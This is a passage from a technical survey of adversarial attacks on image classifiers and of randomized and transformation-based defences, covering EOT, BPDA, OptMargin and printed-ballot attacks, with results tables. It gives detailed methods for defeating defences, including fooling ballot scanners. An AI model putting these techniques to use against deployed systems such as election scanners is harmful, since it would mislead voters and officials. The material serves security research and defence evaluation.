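Kurakin and colleagues had held the phone roughly straight in front of the page, whereas a car's camera records a sign from a changing distance and angle. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) printed attacked stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. They tested the photographs on YOLO, a detector that finds and labels the objects in a scene. For the iterative attack, the destruction rate rose from 32% at the shorter distance to 86% at the longer one. They also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely mislabelled the attacked signs, though in one case it detected a sports ball for two frames. They suggested that a majority vote over the frames would be a sufficient safeguard.

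Lu and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their paper's title suggests. At 1.5 metres YOLO found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so the figures for that distance are based on few images. They also say that much of their attack was directed at outputs unrelated to the stop sign. Distance does not always help the defender. For one-step perturbations computed against a traffic-sign classifier, the destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as the camera moved back, probably because the pattern was coarser.

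They ended by asking whether anyone could make an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions. If not, they thought adversarial examples might have little practical importance.

### Averaging over transformations

An answer came the same month. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced expectation over transformation (EOT). An ordinary targeted attack raises the probability of the wrong label for one exact image. In EOT the attacker chooses a distribution of transformations t, such as rotations, rescalings and changes of light, and maximises an average over all of them:

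average over t of [ log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original, x′ the adversarial version, d a measure of visible difference and λ the weight on keeping that difference small. At each gradient step the attacker samples new transformations, applies them to the current image, computes the gradient through each one and moves along the average gradient. A change that helps under one rotation and hurts under another mostly cancels out, so the changes that accumulate help under most of the sampled transformations.

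Athalye and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs in this way and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, scaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, Inception v3 gave the attacker's chosen label in 96.4% of cases and the correct one in 0.9%. It labelled the original photographs correctly only 70% of the time under the same changes.

For solid objects, they treated each camera position as another transformation. Every pixel in a rendered view is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, so gradients are easy to compute through the rendering. They added random lighting, camera noise and printing errors, and then made two objects on a colour 3D printer. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, the network labelled a turtle "rifle" 82% of the time and "turtle" 2% of the time. The turtle's next most common label after "rifle" was "revolver", so changing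 the view seldom restored the correct label even when it removed the chosen one. The network labelled a baseball "espresso" 59% of the time and correctly 10% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues report that an adversarial perturbation generally has to be larger to survive a wider range of transformations, so surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together takes a larger perturbation, and surviving rotation alone takes a smaller one. Their average change per pixel was about 100 times larger for rendered objects than for flat images.

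A rough calculation shows what sets the price. Suppose that the network has a flat boundary at distance D under each of k transformations, and that the shortest directions across any two of these boundaries have a cosine of ρ. The smallest perturbation that crosses all k boundaries then has length

D · √( k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) )

If the directions are unrelated (ρ = 0), a perturbation must be 10D in size to survive 100 transformations. With ρ = 0.04 it needs to be only 4.5D, and adding more transformations never raises this above 5D. Transforming images at random therefore forces the attacker to use a much larger perturbation only if the transformations change which directions the network is sensitive to. Athalye and colleagues note that EOT must fail in the extreme case where the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value, but the classifier would then be useless too. They conclude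 that random input transformations are not a secure defence, and this applies equally to deliberate random cropping and resizing.

By December, three of the four people who had seen no need to worry had changed their position. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made physical objects that fooled detectors, although the attack needed large perturbations. A small perturbation can be enough when it has to survive only one printer and one camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the printout experiment with 113 printouts and perturbations between 2/255 and 16/255. The attacker computes the loss from the network's output on the photographed print, then passes the gradient back as if printing and photographing had changed nothing, much as in BPDA. Accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many settings. The same images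 worked poorly as attacks when used as digital files, so the perturbations depended on the capture process that Graese and colleagues had expected to remove them.

### Recent measurements with real capture

Results still vary widely in tests done outdoors or in setups that imitate outdoor conditions. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports close to 80% success for printed traffic signs with patterns along their edges, when the attacker has full access to the classifier. The success rate stayed high across viewing angles but fell with distance. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), printed decals on model vehicles, photographed from above, failed in all 21 attempts within the range of altitudes covered by the paper's simulation. The success rate in simulation was 12%, and at that rate 21 failures in a row would happen about 7% of the time.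 The test was therefore too small to show whether the decals work less well in print than in simulation.

Ballots provide a much larger test that is also close to the original claim about scanned text. The classifier decides whether a small printed bubble is blank or filled. An attacker who controls the ballot printer can add faint marks to a blank bubble so that the classifier reads it as a vote. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, attacked 500 blank bubbles with a variant of PGD at 16/255, a strength they judged invisible on paper. The attack succeeded on every bubble against all six classifiers when the images were digital. They then printed the bubbles on a laser printer, which imitates grey with patterns of black dots, and scanned them.

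The effect of printing and scanning depended on the classifier. A linear classifier still misread every bubble, and CaiT, a transformer network, misread 86%. A second transformer misread 16% and the ResNet-20 network 4%, while the other two convolutional networks read every bubble correctly. Printing and scanning also lowered accuracy on ordinary bubbles from over 99% to under 90%, until Mahmood and colleagues put a denoising network in front of the classifiers.

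Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial bubbles, half of them originally blank and half filled. They varied the norm that limited the perturbation, including the L1 norm, which is the sum of the changes to all pixel values. Robust accuracy before and after printing was as follows:

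| Classifier | L-infinity, digital | L-infinity, printed | L1, digital | L1, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50.0% | 58.3% | 50.0% | 60.3% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 100% | 50.0% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 97.1% |
| CaiT | 50.0% | 54.0% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

A figure of 50% usually means that the classifier read every bubble, blank or filled, as filled, which is all a dishonest printer needs. Printing made the L-infinity attack ineffective against two networks but barely affected either attack on CaiT. The digital results would have misled anyone choosing the safest classifier, because the two networks that did worst against the L-infinity attack on digital images did best against it after printing.

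Kamal and colleagues also compared the printed perturbations with their digital originals. On average, printing introduced slightly less error into the L-infinity perturbations than into the L1 ones, yet the printed L1 attack was more effective against three of the four classifiers. How accurately a printer reproduces a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to whether the attack will still work.

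Those attackers had full access to the classifier. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems*, Acharya, Barnett and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned another 20,000 bubbles made by attackers who could only query the classifier or train a substitute for it. The gap between digital and printed results was even larger than for white-box attacks. Some black-box methods search for the nearest point on the decision boundary, so their examples may cross it by too little to survive printing and scanning.

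## Majority voting in a region around the input

A scanner gives the classifier one altered copy of an image, and the label depends on how that copy came out. A defender can instead classify many altered copies and take the majority label. Cao and Gong (2017) built a defence on this idea in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*. It relies on their observation that adversarial examples are close to the decision boundary, so a region around such an image should contain many points of the true class.

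*Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) notes that ordinary images are often very close to a boundary too. The vote therefore depends on how much of the surrounding region each class occupies, which Cao and Gong measured directly.

### The measurement and the vote

They took one random MNIST image of a zero and attacked it with three versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which minimise the L0 norm (the number of changed pixel values), the L2 norm and the L-infinity norm. Each version produced nine adversarial images, one for every wrong digit. They then drew 10,000 random points from a hypercube with r = 0.3 around the original and each adversarial image, so each pixel value could change by up to 0.3 but had to stay between 0 and 1. The network labelled almost all the points around the original as zeros, and it did the same for a majority of the points around most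 of the adversarial images.

The defence, called region-based classification, draws random points from the hypercube around each input, runs an existing network on each point and outputs the most common label. The network needs no retraining, but Cao and Gong used 1,000 points per image in their tests, which makes classification take about 1,000 times as much computation.

The hypercube must be large enough to reach the true class from an adversarial image but small enough to stay mostly within the true class around an ordinary one. Cao and Gong increase its size, r, from 0 in steps of 0.01 until the vote's accuracy on 5,000 ordinary images falls below that of the undefended network. They keep the last value before the fall because a larger r forces an attacker to move farther past the boundary. The search needs no adversarial images, which helps because the defender may not know what attack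 to expect. It gave r = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10, and accuracy on clean test images stayed at 99.4% and 90.1%, respectively.

### How large the noise is

The hypercube is small when measured one pixel at a time, but a typical point in it is far from the centre. A value drawn evenly between −r and r has a standard deviation of r/√3, so the noise has an L2 norm of about

r · √(d/3)

For MNIST's 784 pixels and r = 0.3, the noise has an L2 norm of about 4.9 before any clipping at black or white. The targeted Carlini-Wagner L2 perturbations averaged 2.0, so the noise is 2.4 times as large. On CIFAR-10, the noise has a norm of 0.64 and the perturbation 0.19, making the noise 3.3 times as large. These ratios fit Tabacof and Valle's finding that images leave the adversarial region completely only when the noise is considerably stronger than the perturbation.

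The length of the noise doesn't explain why the true class wins the vote, because zero-mean noise moves fewer than half of the copies back across a flat boundary. On MNIST, part of the reason may be that the hypercube contains no values below 0 (black) or above 1 (white). A black pixel takes values between 0 and 0.3, with an average of 0.15. If an attacker has raised it to 0.1, it takes values between 0 and 0.4, with an average of 0.2, so only half of the attacker's change remains on average. The same happens at white pixels, while the average contrast between black and white falls only from 1 to 0.7.

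Suppose that the original digit's distance D from a flat boundary also shrinks to 0.7D. An attacked image with overshoot s then returns to the correct side, on average, when

0.5(D + s) < 0.7D

or when s is less than 0.4D. This is a rough estimate, because changes larger than 0.3 lose less than half of their strength and a network need not respond to contrast in proportion. But it shows that the vote on MNIST partly works by weakening the perturbation, much as binarization does.

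This effect should be much weaker on CIFAR-10, where r is only 0.02 and most pixel values are farther than that from either end of the range. There the vote can work only if the boundary is curved or there are several boundaries. For an image with an overshoot of 0.0018, about 1% of a typical perturbation, the earlier recession formula implies that the boundary must bend away from the original with an average radius of about 110 or less. That radius is almost 600 times the length of the perturbation, so a very slight bend would be enough.

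### Results against existing attacks

Cao and Gong attacked 100 images from each collection, aiming at all nine wrong labels in turn. Against the undefended network, the Carlini-Wagner attacks always succeeded. Against the vote, their targeted success was below 20% on MNIST and below 7% on CIFAR-10. Untargeted attacks did much better:

| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
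|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L0 | 19.1% | 95% | 6.3% | 41% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |
| Fast gradient sign | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |

The untargeted attacker tries all nine targets and needs only one to work, but this can explain only part of the difference. On MNIST, the targeted L2 attack reached its chosen label in about two of 900 attempts, but for 19 of the 100 digits, at least one attacked version received a wrong label. For most of those digits, the vote must have chosen a class that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target. Judging the defence by the low targeted success rates therefore overstates how often the vote restores the correct label.

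L0 attacks did better against the vote than the other Carlini-Wagner attacks, which Cao and Gong attribute to a larger distance from the boundary. They also found that attacks with larger perturbations tended to do better. The iterative gradient sign attack was far more successful on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Its steps of 1/256 were about half of its average targeted perturbation on CIFAR-10 but only about 2% on MNIST, so it may have overshot the boundary by a larger fraction on CIFAR-10.

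### Going farther past the boundary

An attacker who knows about the vote can push an image farther into the wrong region. Cao and Gong tested a simple version that multiplies an existing perturbation δ by a constant:

x″ = x + (1 + α)δ

They considered the vote unsuitable for gradient-based attacks because its output jumps from one label to another, so they computed δ against the undefended network. On MNIST, the L2 version succeeded 50% of the time when the perturbations were enlarged by 25%, and its success rate peaked at 64% when they were doubled. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity version needed a 75% increase to reach 50%, and it peaked at 85% with perturbations 2.8 times their original size. Larger increases lowered the targeted success rate because they pushed images past the target class into another.

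Majority voting protected CIFAR-10 images better than it would have if the decision boundary were flat. The typical distance to the boundary is 0.19, so a perturbation 75% longer than that puts an image about 12 standard deviations of the noise past it. With a flat boundary, nearly every random copy would keep the wrong label, but about half of the attacks failed. Either the wrong region must have been narrow in many directions, or the longer perturbation must have entered a third class.

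Scaling the perturbation was also weaker than an existing attack, the high-confidence Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a new perturbation at each confidence setting κ instead of continuing in a straight line. This attack reached 100% targeted success on MNIST at κ of about 20, with perturbations 70% larger than at κ = 0, and on CIFAR-10 with perturbations twice as large. An untargeted attacker who combined DeepFool with Carlini-Wagner at different confidence settings also fooled the vote every time. The average successful perturbation was 1.58 on MNIST, compared with 1.35 for the undefended network, and 0.19 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.11.

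Cao and Gong reply that some of the strongly altered digits no longer looked like their original class. A person would also read such an image differently, so it isn't a successful adversarial example, and the true success rates on MNIST are somewhat lower. But the untargeted attack on MNIST needed perturbations only 17% larger on average, so this objection hardly applies to it. The vote did make attacks harder, which was the narrower goal Cao and Gong had set themselves.

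### Fooling shifted copies together

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, attacked the vote by imitating it. Their OptMargin attack treats the network as 20 classifiers, each of which sees the image after a different fixed shift vᵢ in pixel space. It minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ₁ + … + ℓ₂₀)

where ℓᵢ is the lead of the true class over the highest other class at x′ + vᵢ, or zero if the true class is behind. Nineteen of the shifts are random vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. The last is zero, so the image must also fool the ordinary network. The attack asks for no confidence margin on any copy, but an image that just barely fools all 20 copies has a margin in space.

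Cao and Gong had thought the vote had no usable gradients. OptMargin avoids this problem by using the ordinary gradient of each of the 20 copies instead of differentiating the vote. The shifts stay fixed throughout the optimisation, whereas EOT usually draws new transformations at each step.

He and colleagues tested 100 images from each dataset on a region classifier with 100 random points, using Cao and Gong's values of r. OptBrittle is their name for the Carlini-Wagner attack at κ = 0. The accuracies below are for networks with ordinary training. The perturbation size is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, the L2 norm divided by √d, with CIFAR-10 values on a scale from 0 to 255.

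| Images | MNIST, accuracy of vote | MNIST, mean RMS change | CIFAR-10, accuracy of vote | CIFAR-10, mean RMS change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0 | 93% | 0 |
| OptBrittle | 95% | 0.0732 | 71% | 0.824 |
| OptMargin | 1% | 0.158 | 5% | 1.13 |

The perturbations grew by 116% on MNIST and 37% on CIFAR-10. At κ = 40, the Carlini-Wagner attack produced even larger perturbations, with RMS changes of 0.214 and 2.86. The vote also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 93%, so a value of r that is harmless for one network can reduce accuracy on another.

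Fooling 20 copies of an image can be enough to fool a vote over the whole hypercube. Suppose the boundary is flat and each shift has an RMS length of ε. The part of each shift perpendicular to the boundary then has a standard deviation of about ε, and the largest of 19 such parts in the direction of the true class is typically 1.8ε. To fool every copy, the attacker must place the image that far past the boundary. He and colleagues used ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which gives a distance of 0.058. This is five standard deviations of the noise in the vote, so nearly all of the random points should receive the wrong label.

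The average L2 norm on CIFAR-10 rose by 0.067, from 0.179 to 0.246, close to this estimate. On MNIST, where ε was 0.3, the same calculation predicts an increase of 0.55, but the norm rose by 2.4, from 2.0 to 4.4. Curvature could explain the gap, because a boundary that bends around the attacked image leaves many of the shifted copies in the true class until the image has moved much further past the boundary. Neighbouring classes don't obstruct an untargeted attacker in the same way, since any wrong label counts as a success.

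Even when combined with adversarial training, the vote failed on most OptMargin images, with an accuracy of 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. Adding the vote to the adversarially trained MNIST network lowered its accuracy on fast-gradient-sign images from 94% to 54%. On OptBrittle images, adversarial training lowered the vote's accuracy from 95% to 89% on MNIST but raised it from 71% to 79% on CIFAR-10. The increase on CIFAR-10 goes against the simple expectation that noise helps less when the boundary is flatter.

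A small test on 450 ImageNet photographs gave similar results. The vote correctly labelled 66% of ordinary images and 64% of OptBrittle images, but only 16% of OptMargin images. The average RMS change was 0.000526 for OptBrittle and about twice that, 0.00101, for OptMargin, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, studied the same kind of noise on another ImageNet network. They classified a single noisy copy instead of taking a vote, reasoning that an attacker who can fool most copies can also fool the majority. With values moving by up to 0.1, the network correctly labelled 79% of images from a Carlini-Wagner L2 attack that did not account for the defence, but only 35% from the fast gradient sign method. An adaptive attack using BPDA defeated the defence, but it needed more steps and larger perturbations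 as the noise increased. Raising the target's probability to 0.6 took about 35 steps when values could move by 0.1 and about 100 when they could move by 0.2. Sharad and colleagues suggest that this might be enough protection where attackers have little time or can make only very small changes.

### Distances and neighbours in random directions

He and colleagues also examined what surrounds each kind of image beyond the hypercube. From every CIFAR-10 image they followed 1,000 random directions at right angles to one another. On MNIST they followed 784 such directions both forwards and backwards, for 1,568 in all. They checked the label at regular intervals along each path until it changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. They plotted the distances from shortest to longest, using colour to show the neighbouring class and a line to mark the typical length of the noise used in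 the vote.

For OptBrittle images, the curve stayed low across most directions, and the class on the other side was usually the true one. He and colleagues report that a small step in nearly every direction crossed into the true class. Near a single flat boundary, about half of the directions would lead away from it, so the true class must largely surround these images. This agrees with the curvature that Fawzi and colleagues measured, and explains how the vote can beat the limit for a flat boundary.

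The search's steps were small compared with the distances around ordinary images, but too large for the plots to show the boundary's shape right next to the image. On CIFAR-10, the search checked the label every 2 units of RMS change, so its first step had an L2 norm of 0.43, more than twice the average OptBrittle perturbation. The plots still cover the distances that matter for the vote.

OptMargin images had higher curves, with a median distance to a boundary above the typical length of the noise, so many of the random points used in the vote kept the wrong label. They were still less stable under random changes than ordinary images, but no single cut-off on the minimum or median distance could separate OptMargin images from ordinary ones on MNIST without many mistakes.

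He and colleagues measured purity, the share of random directions that lead to the most common neighbouring class, or to the two or three most common. OptBrittle images had especially high purity, and their main neighbouring class was usually the true one, so the sampled points that fell outside the adversarial class mostly received the same label. The true class was less prominent around OptMargin images on MNIST. Even a larger hypercube might fail on those images, because the points outside the adversarial class could be split among several wrong classes.

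Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training usually made the neighbouring classes in their 50 closest directions more varied. They measured this around ordinary images, and it doesn't predict how a vote among random points around attacked images would split.

He and colleagues then trained a small neural network to recognise adversarial images from the sorted distances and the first three purity scores. On MNIST, the version trained on OptMargin examples wrongly flagged 9.6% of ordinary images, and it missed 7.2% of OptMargin images and 0.6% of OptBrittle ones. They report this as 90.4% accuracy, based on only the worst of the three error rates. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the corresponding accuracy was 96.4%.

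These figures are not directly comparable with the vote's accuracy, because the new classifier flags an image without restoring its label. The classifier is also slow, taking about 70 seconds to follow 1,000 directions for an ordinary image on the slowest CIFAR-10 network.

The classifier's performance depended heavily on which attack it was trained on. When He and colleagues trained it only on OptBrittle images, it missed 74% of the OptMargin images on MNIST. They warn that a more sophisticated attack might produce images whose surroundings resemble those of ordinary images more closely. OptMargin was not designed to imitate the distances or neighbouring classes found around ordinary images, so its failure to fool the classifier is little evidence that an attack designed to do so would also fail.

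### Persistence

In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) use the share of noisy copies that keep an image's label to measure how firmly the image belongs to its assigned class. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and call an image (γ, σ)-stable if the network gives at least a share γ of the noisy copies the same label as the image itself. The image's γ-persistence is the largest σ up to which this remains true. They mostly use γ = 0.7, which requires at least 70% of the copies to keep the label.

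For an image at distance D from a flat boundary, the 0.7-persistence is D/Φ⁻¹(0.7), or about 1.9D. The same formula applies on both sides, so if an attacker moves an image in a straight line across the boundary, its persistence should fall to zero at the crossing and then rise at the same rate.

By contrast, Bell and colleagues found that persistence dropped sharply near the boundary on the line from an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version labelled "indigo bunting". It did not recover on the other side, although it would have if the boundary were flat. They take this as a sign that the boundary curves in favour of the original class.

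They also compared average 0.7-persistence across networks:

| Network and data | Ordinary images | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Small single-layer network, strong regularisation, MNIST | 1.92 | 12.22 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units, MNIST | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Largest convolutional network, MNIST | 0.793 | 0.0929 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet goldfinches | 0.0155 | 0.0049 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet goldfinches | 0.0146 | 0.0011 |

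Regularisation here means a training penalty that keeps the network's weights small. In the small single-layer networks, adversarial images were more stable than ordinary ones because the attacks needed such large perturbations that the images often ended up well inside the wrong class. Majority voting would protect those networks poorly, even though they are harder to attack.

Although PGD does not stop at the boundary, its images had an average persistence of 0.0012 on VGG-16, compared with 0.0145 for ordinary images. This fits the cone-shaped region of wrong predictions that Bell and colleagues and Roth and colleagues describe.

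Low persistence doesn't mean that a vote will recover the right label. As Bell and colleagues increased the noise around the adversarial goldfinch, "indigo bunting" soon lost its lead. "Goldfinch" then led for a short range of σ before other classes overtook it. For some images, the true class never regained the lead. A defender who uses one noise strength for every image can easily miss the range where the true class leads, if there is one.

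Persistence might help to detect attacks, though Bell and colleagues warn that adaptive attackers may get around such a detector. Attackers can already raise persistence with OptMargin, which fools the network at many shifted points, so the network keeps giving the wrong label under more noise.

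## Compression, resizing and stacks of random transformations

Random noise does not depend on what an image shows. JPEG compression, resizing and denoising alter the image in more structured ways, so they might weaken a perturbation more than they degrade the picture. In 2017 and 2018, three groups reported that such transformations restored the correct labels of many attacked ImageNet photographs, in some tests nearly all of them. Most of the attacks in their tests were not designed to counter the defence. Within months, adaptive attacks had reduced the accuracy of all three defences to 0%. Later defences added far more randomness but had little lasting success.

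### What each transformation does to a perturbation

JPEG compression divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of some step. With a step of 16, if an attacker raises an amount from 3 to 6, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. Raising it from 7 to 9 moves the rounded value from 0 to 16, which makes the change eight times as large. When the original amount is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples, the two effects cancel out on average, because a change of size a crosses a rounding point with probability a/16 and then becomes 16. JPEG therefore weakens a perturbation mainly in the fine patterns that the photograph hardly contains, where the amounts start close to zero.

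Guo and colleagues tested JPEG compression, cropping and a reduction to eight levels per colour, and proposed two stronger transformations. The first, total variance minimization, keeps a random half of the pixel values and computes the smoothest image z that roughly agrees with them:

minimise ‖K · (z − x)‖ + λ · TV(z)

K is 1 for the values the method keeps and 0 for the rest, TV is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets the weight given to smoothness. Faint speckle adds a lot to TV, so the minimisation removes it, along with some of the photograph's texture.

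The second, image quilting, discards the attacked pixels. It rebuilds the image from 5×5 patches, choosing similar ones from a database of a million patches of clean photographs and hiding the seams. The attacker can still influence the result, because the attacked patches determine which clean patches count as similar.

Resizing moves pixels but barely changes their values. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) enlarge a 299×299 image to a random size of up to 330×330 and place it at a random position on a black 331×331 background, which gives 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The perturbation keeps nearly all its strength but no longer lines up with the gradients the attacker used, much as when Graese and colleagues shifted digits by one pixel.

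*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) introduced a defence that replaces a random pixel with another from a small window around it. It repeats this 100 times, mostly outside the area that the network relies on to recognise the object, which changes only about 0.1% of the pixels. A denoising step then splits the image into wavelets, which are patterns of different sizes and positions, and shrinks the amount of each one towards zero, using a threshold that adapts to the image, whereas JPEG's rounding steps are fixed.

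### Results against unaware attacks

Guo and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 network with the fast gradient sign method, its iterative version, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. They enlarged the perturbations to set sizes of up to about 8% of the image's L2 length. DeepFool had needed only 0.19% to fool GoogLeNet, so many of these images must have been far past the nearest boundary. If the boundary were flat, a transformation would have to remove about 97% of a perturbation 30 times as long as necessary. Yet averaging the network's predictions over 30 random crops, which remove none of the perturbation inside the crop, gave the correct label for 40–60% of the attacked images. The crops probably worked by changing which directions the network was sensitive to. Total variance minimization and quilting gave the correct label for 30–40%. Without any transformation, the network was 76% accurate on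 clean images, and quilting reduced this severely.

Guo and colleagues then retrained the network on transformed images, which brought clean accuracy up to 65–70%. They say that their best defences eliminate 60% of strong gray-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box attacks. In their black-box test, the attacker computed the perturbations on the old network and the defender used the retrained one. In the gray-box test, the attacker had the retrained network but did not know about the transformation. These are the accuracies in the gray-box test, with perturbations averaging 6% of the image's length:

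| Images | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| Fast gradient sign | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

Quilting had an accuracy of about 65% in the black-box test. Accuracy fell to between 31% and 40% when the attacker had the right network but still ignored the quilting, so much of quilting's success in the black-box test came from the change of network.

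Xie and colleagues reported a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. On 5,000 photographs that all four of their networks had labelled correctly, random resizing and padding lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. On Inception-v3, accuracy against a Carlini-Wagner attack that did not account for the defence rose from 0% to 96.9%. Against the fast gradient sign method at 10/255, it rose only from 33.0% to 52.4%.

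Xie and colleagues also tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it and computed perturbations that worked for 21 fixed patterns of size and position. Accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack fell to 62.9%. They considered an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible".

Prakash and colleagues used a majority vote over ten runs and restored the correct label for 98.0% of Carlini-Wagner images, 90.3% of DeepFool images and 81.5% of fast-gradient-sign images. Among ordinary images that the network had labelled correctly, 98.9% kept their label. JPEG compression alone corrected 85.5% of the Carlini-Wagner images and 49.1% of the fast-gradient-sign images. With JPEG, 96.1% of ordinary images kept their label. None of these attacks took the defence into account.

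The three papers explain their results differently. Xie and colleagues argue that iterative attacks fit their perturbations too closely to one network and one alignment of pixels, and that randomness stops an attacker from adjusting to the new alignment. Guo and colleagues attribute their results mostly to randomness and to the lack of usable gradients through their two best transformations. Prakash and colleagues also wanted a step without gradients, but they start from the observation that networks tolerate natural noise, while attacks change the whole image, including the background.

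Xie and colleagues enlarged every image from 330×330 to 331×331, without any randomness, and Inception-v3 correctly labelled 97.8% of the adversarial images made with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The fragility of the perturbations is therefore enough to explain the results against attackers who don't know about the defence. But fragility gives no protection once the attacker includes the enlargement in the attack, so a defender facing an adaptive attacker has to rely on missing gradients or randomness.

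### How BPDA replaces a missing gradient

Suppose that an image has one pixel with value x, and the defender rounds it to the nearest of eight levels, 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Call the rounding g. The network computes the wrong label's lead over the true one as

f(v) = 10 · (v − 0.5)

where v is the rounded value. At x = 0.45, the pixel rounds to 3/7, or about 0.43, and the wrong label is behind by 0.7. The attacker wants to know whether to raise or lower x. But a tiny change to x leaves the rounded value where it is, so the gradient of f(g(x)) is zero and gives no direction.

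BPDA keeps the real rounding when computing the output, but when computing the gradient it treats the rounding as if it had changed nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(v), evaluated at v = g(x)

The gradient is then 10, so the attacker raises x. With steps of 0.02, x goes to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51. The first two steps don't change the output. At the third, the pixel rounds to 4/7 and the wrong label leads by 0.7.

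*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced this technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker can treat the transformation as the identity function when computing gradients, because its output has to stay close to its input for the classifier to remain accurate on ordinary images. For other steps, the attacker can use any smooth function that behaves similarly. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more iterations. It also needs the real transformation when computing the output. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation there as well, the attack became much weaker or failed completely.

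### Adaptive attacks on these defences

Athalye and colleagues say a defence has obfuscated gradients if its design prevents an attacker from making progress by following the gradient. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they defeated six of these completely and one partially.

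Athalye and colleagues attacked Guo and colleagues' defences using EOT for cropping, BPDA for JPEG compression and the reduction in colour levels, and both for total variance minimization and quilting. The attack reduced the strongest defence's accuracy to 0% and could produce any chosen label with a perturbation of 1% of the image's length, the smallest that Guo and colleagues had considered. Athalye and colleagues say the defence may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how the quilting works.

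Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had left the model with an accuracy of 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0.0% with an L-infinity budget of 0.031, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model mislabelled the image all ten times. The earlier attack had fitted its perturbations to the same 21 patterns throughout, while EOT drew new ones at every step. The attacker did not need to try all 12,528 patterns, because a perturbation that fools the model on a varied sample of them usually fools it on the rest.

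Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, used BPDA to reduce the accuracy of pixel deflection to 0% with perturbations of up to 4/255. When the attack aimed for a chosen wrong label, it succeeded on 97% of images. They also object to testing a defence only against attackers who are unaware of it, since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place. Carlini and Wagner had defined the unaware attacker to show that some defences fail even against a very weak attacker, and many published defences already pass that test.

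Randomness hindered attacks less than attackers and defenders had assumed. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated the attacks with one random draw per step instead of 30. The attacks succeeded on 99.0% of images against Guo and colleagues' defence and on 100% against Xie and colleagues'. The attack on Xie and colleagues' defence took 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 in the 2018 version. Because each step uses a new draw, a long attack made of small steps averages over the transformations without explicitly using EOT.

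### The Barrage of Random Transforms

If a little randomness is easy to average out, a defender can add more. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak transformations. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the defence applies a random set of transformations to each image, in random order and each at a random strength. The transformations include JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising. The hope is that an adversarial change that survives one combination will fail under most others.

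A blog post by NVIDIA, whose processors ran the experiments, reports a top-5 accuracy of 57.1% under attack when the defence applied up to 25 transformations, 24 times that of earlier defences. (Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as correct if the true label is among the network's five most probable.) With ten transformations, no attack produced the label the attacker had chosen. Raff and colleagues' tests included the methods that had defeated the earlier defences, BPDA and repeated random draws (up to 40 per step).

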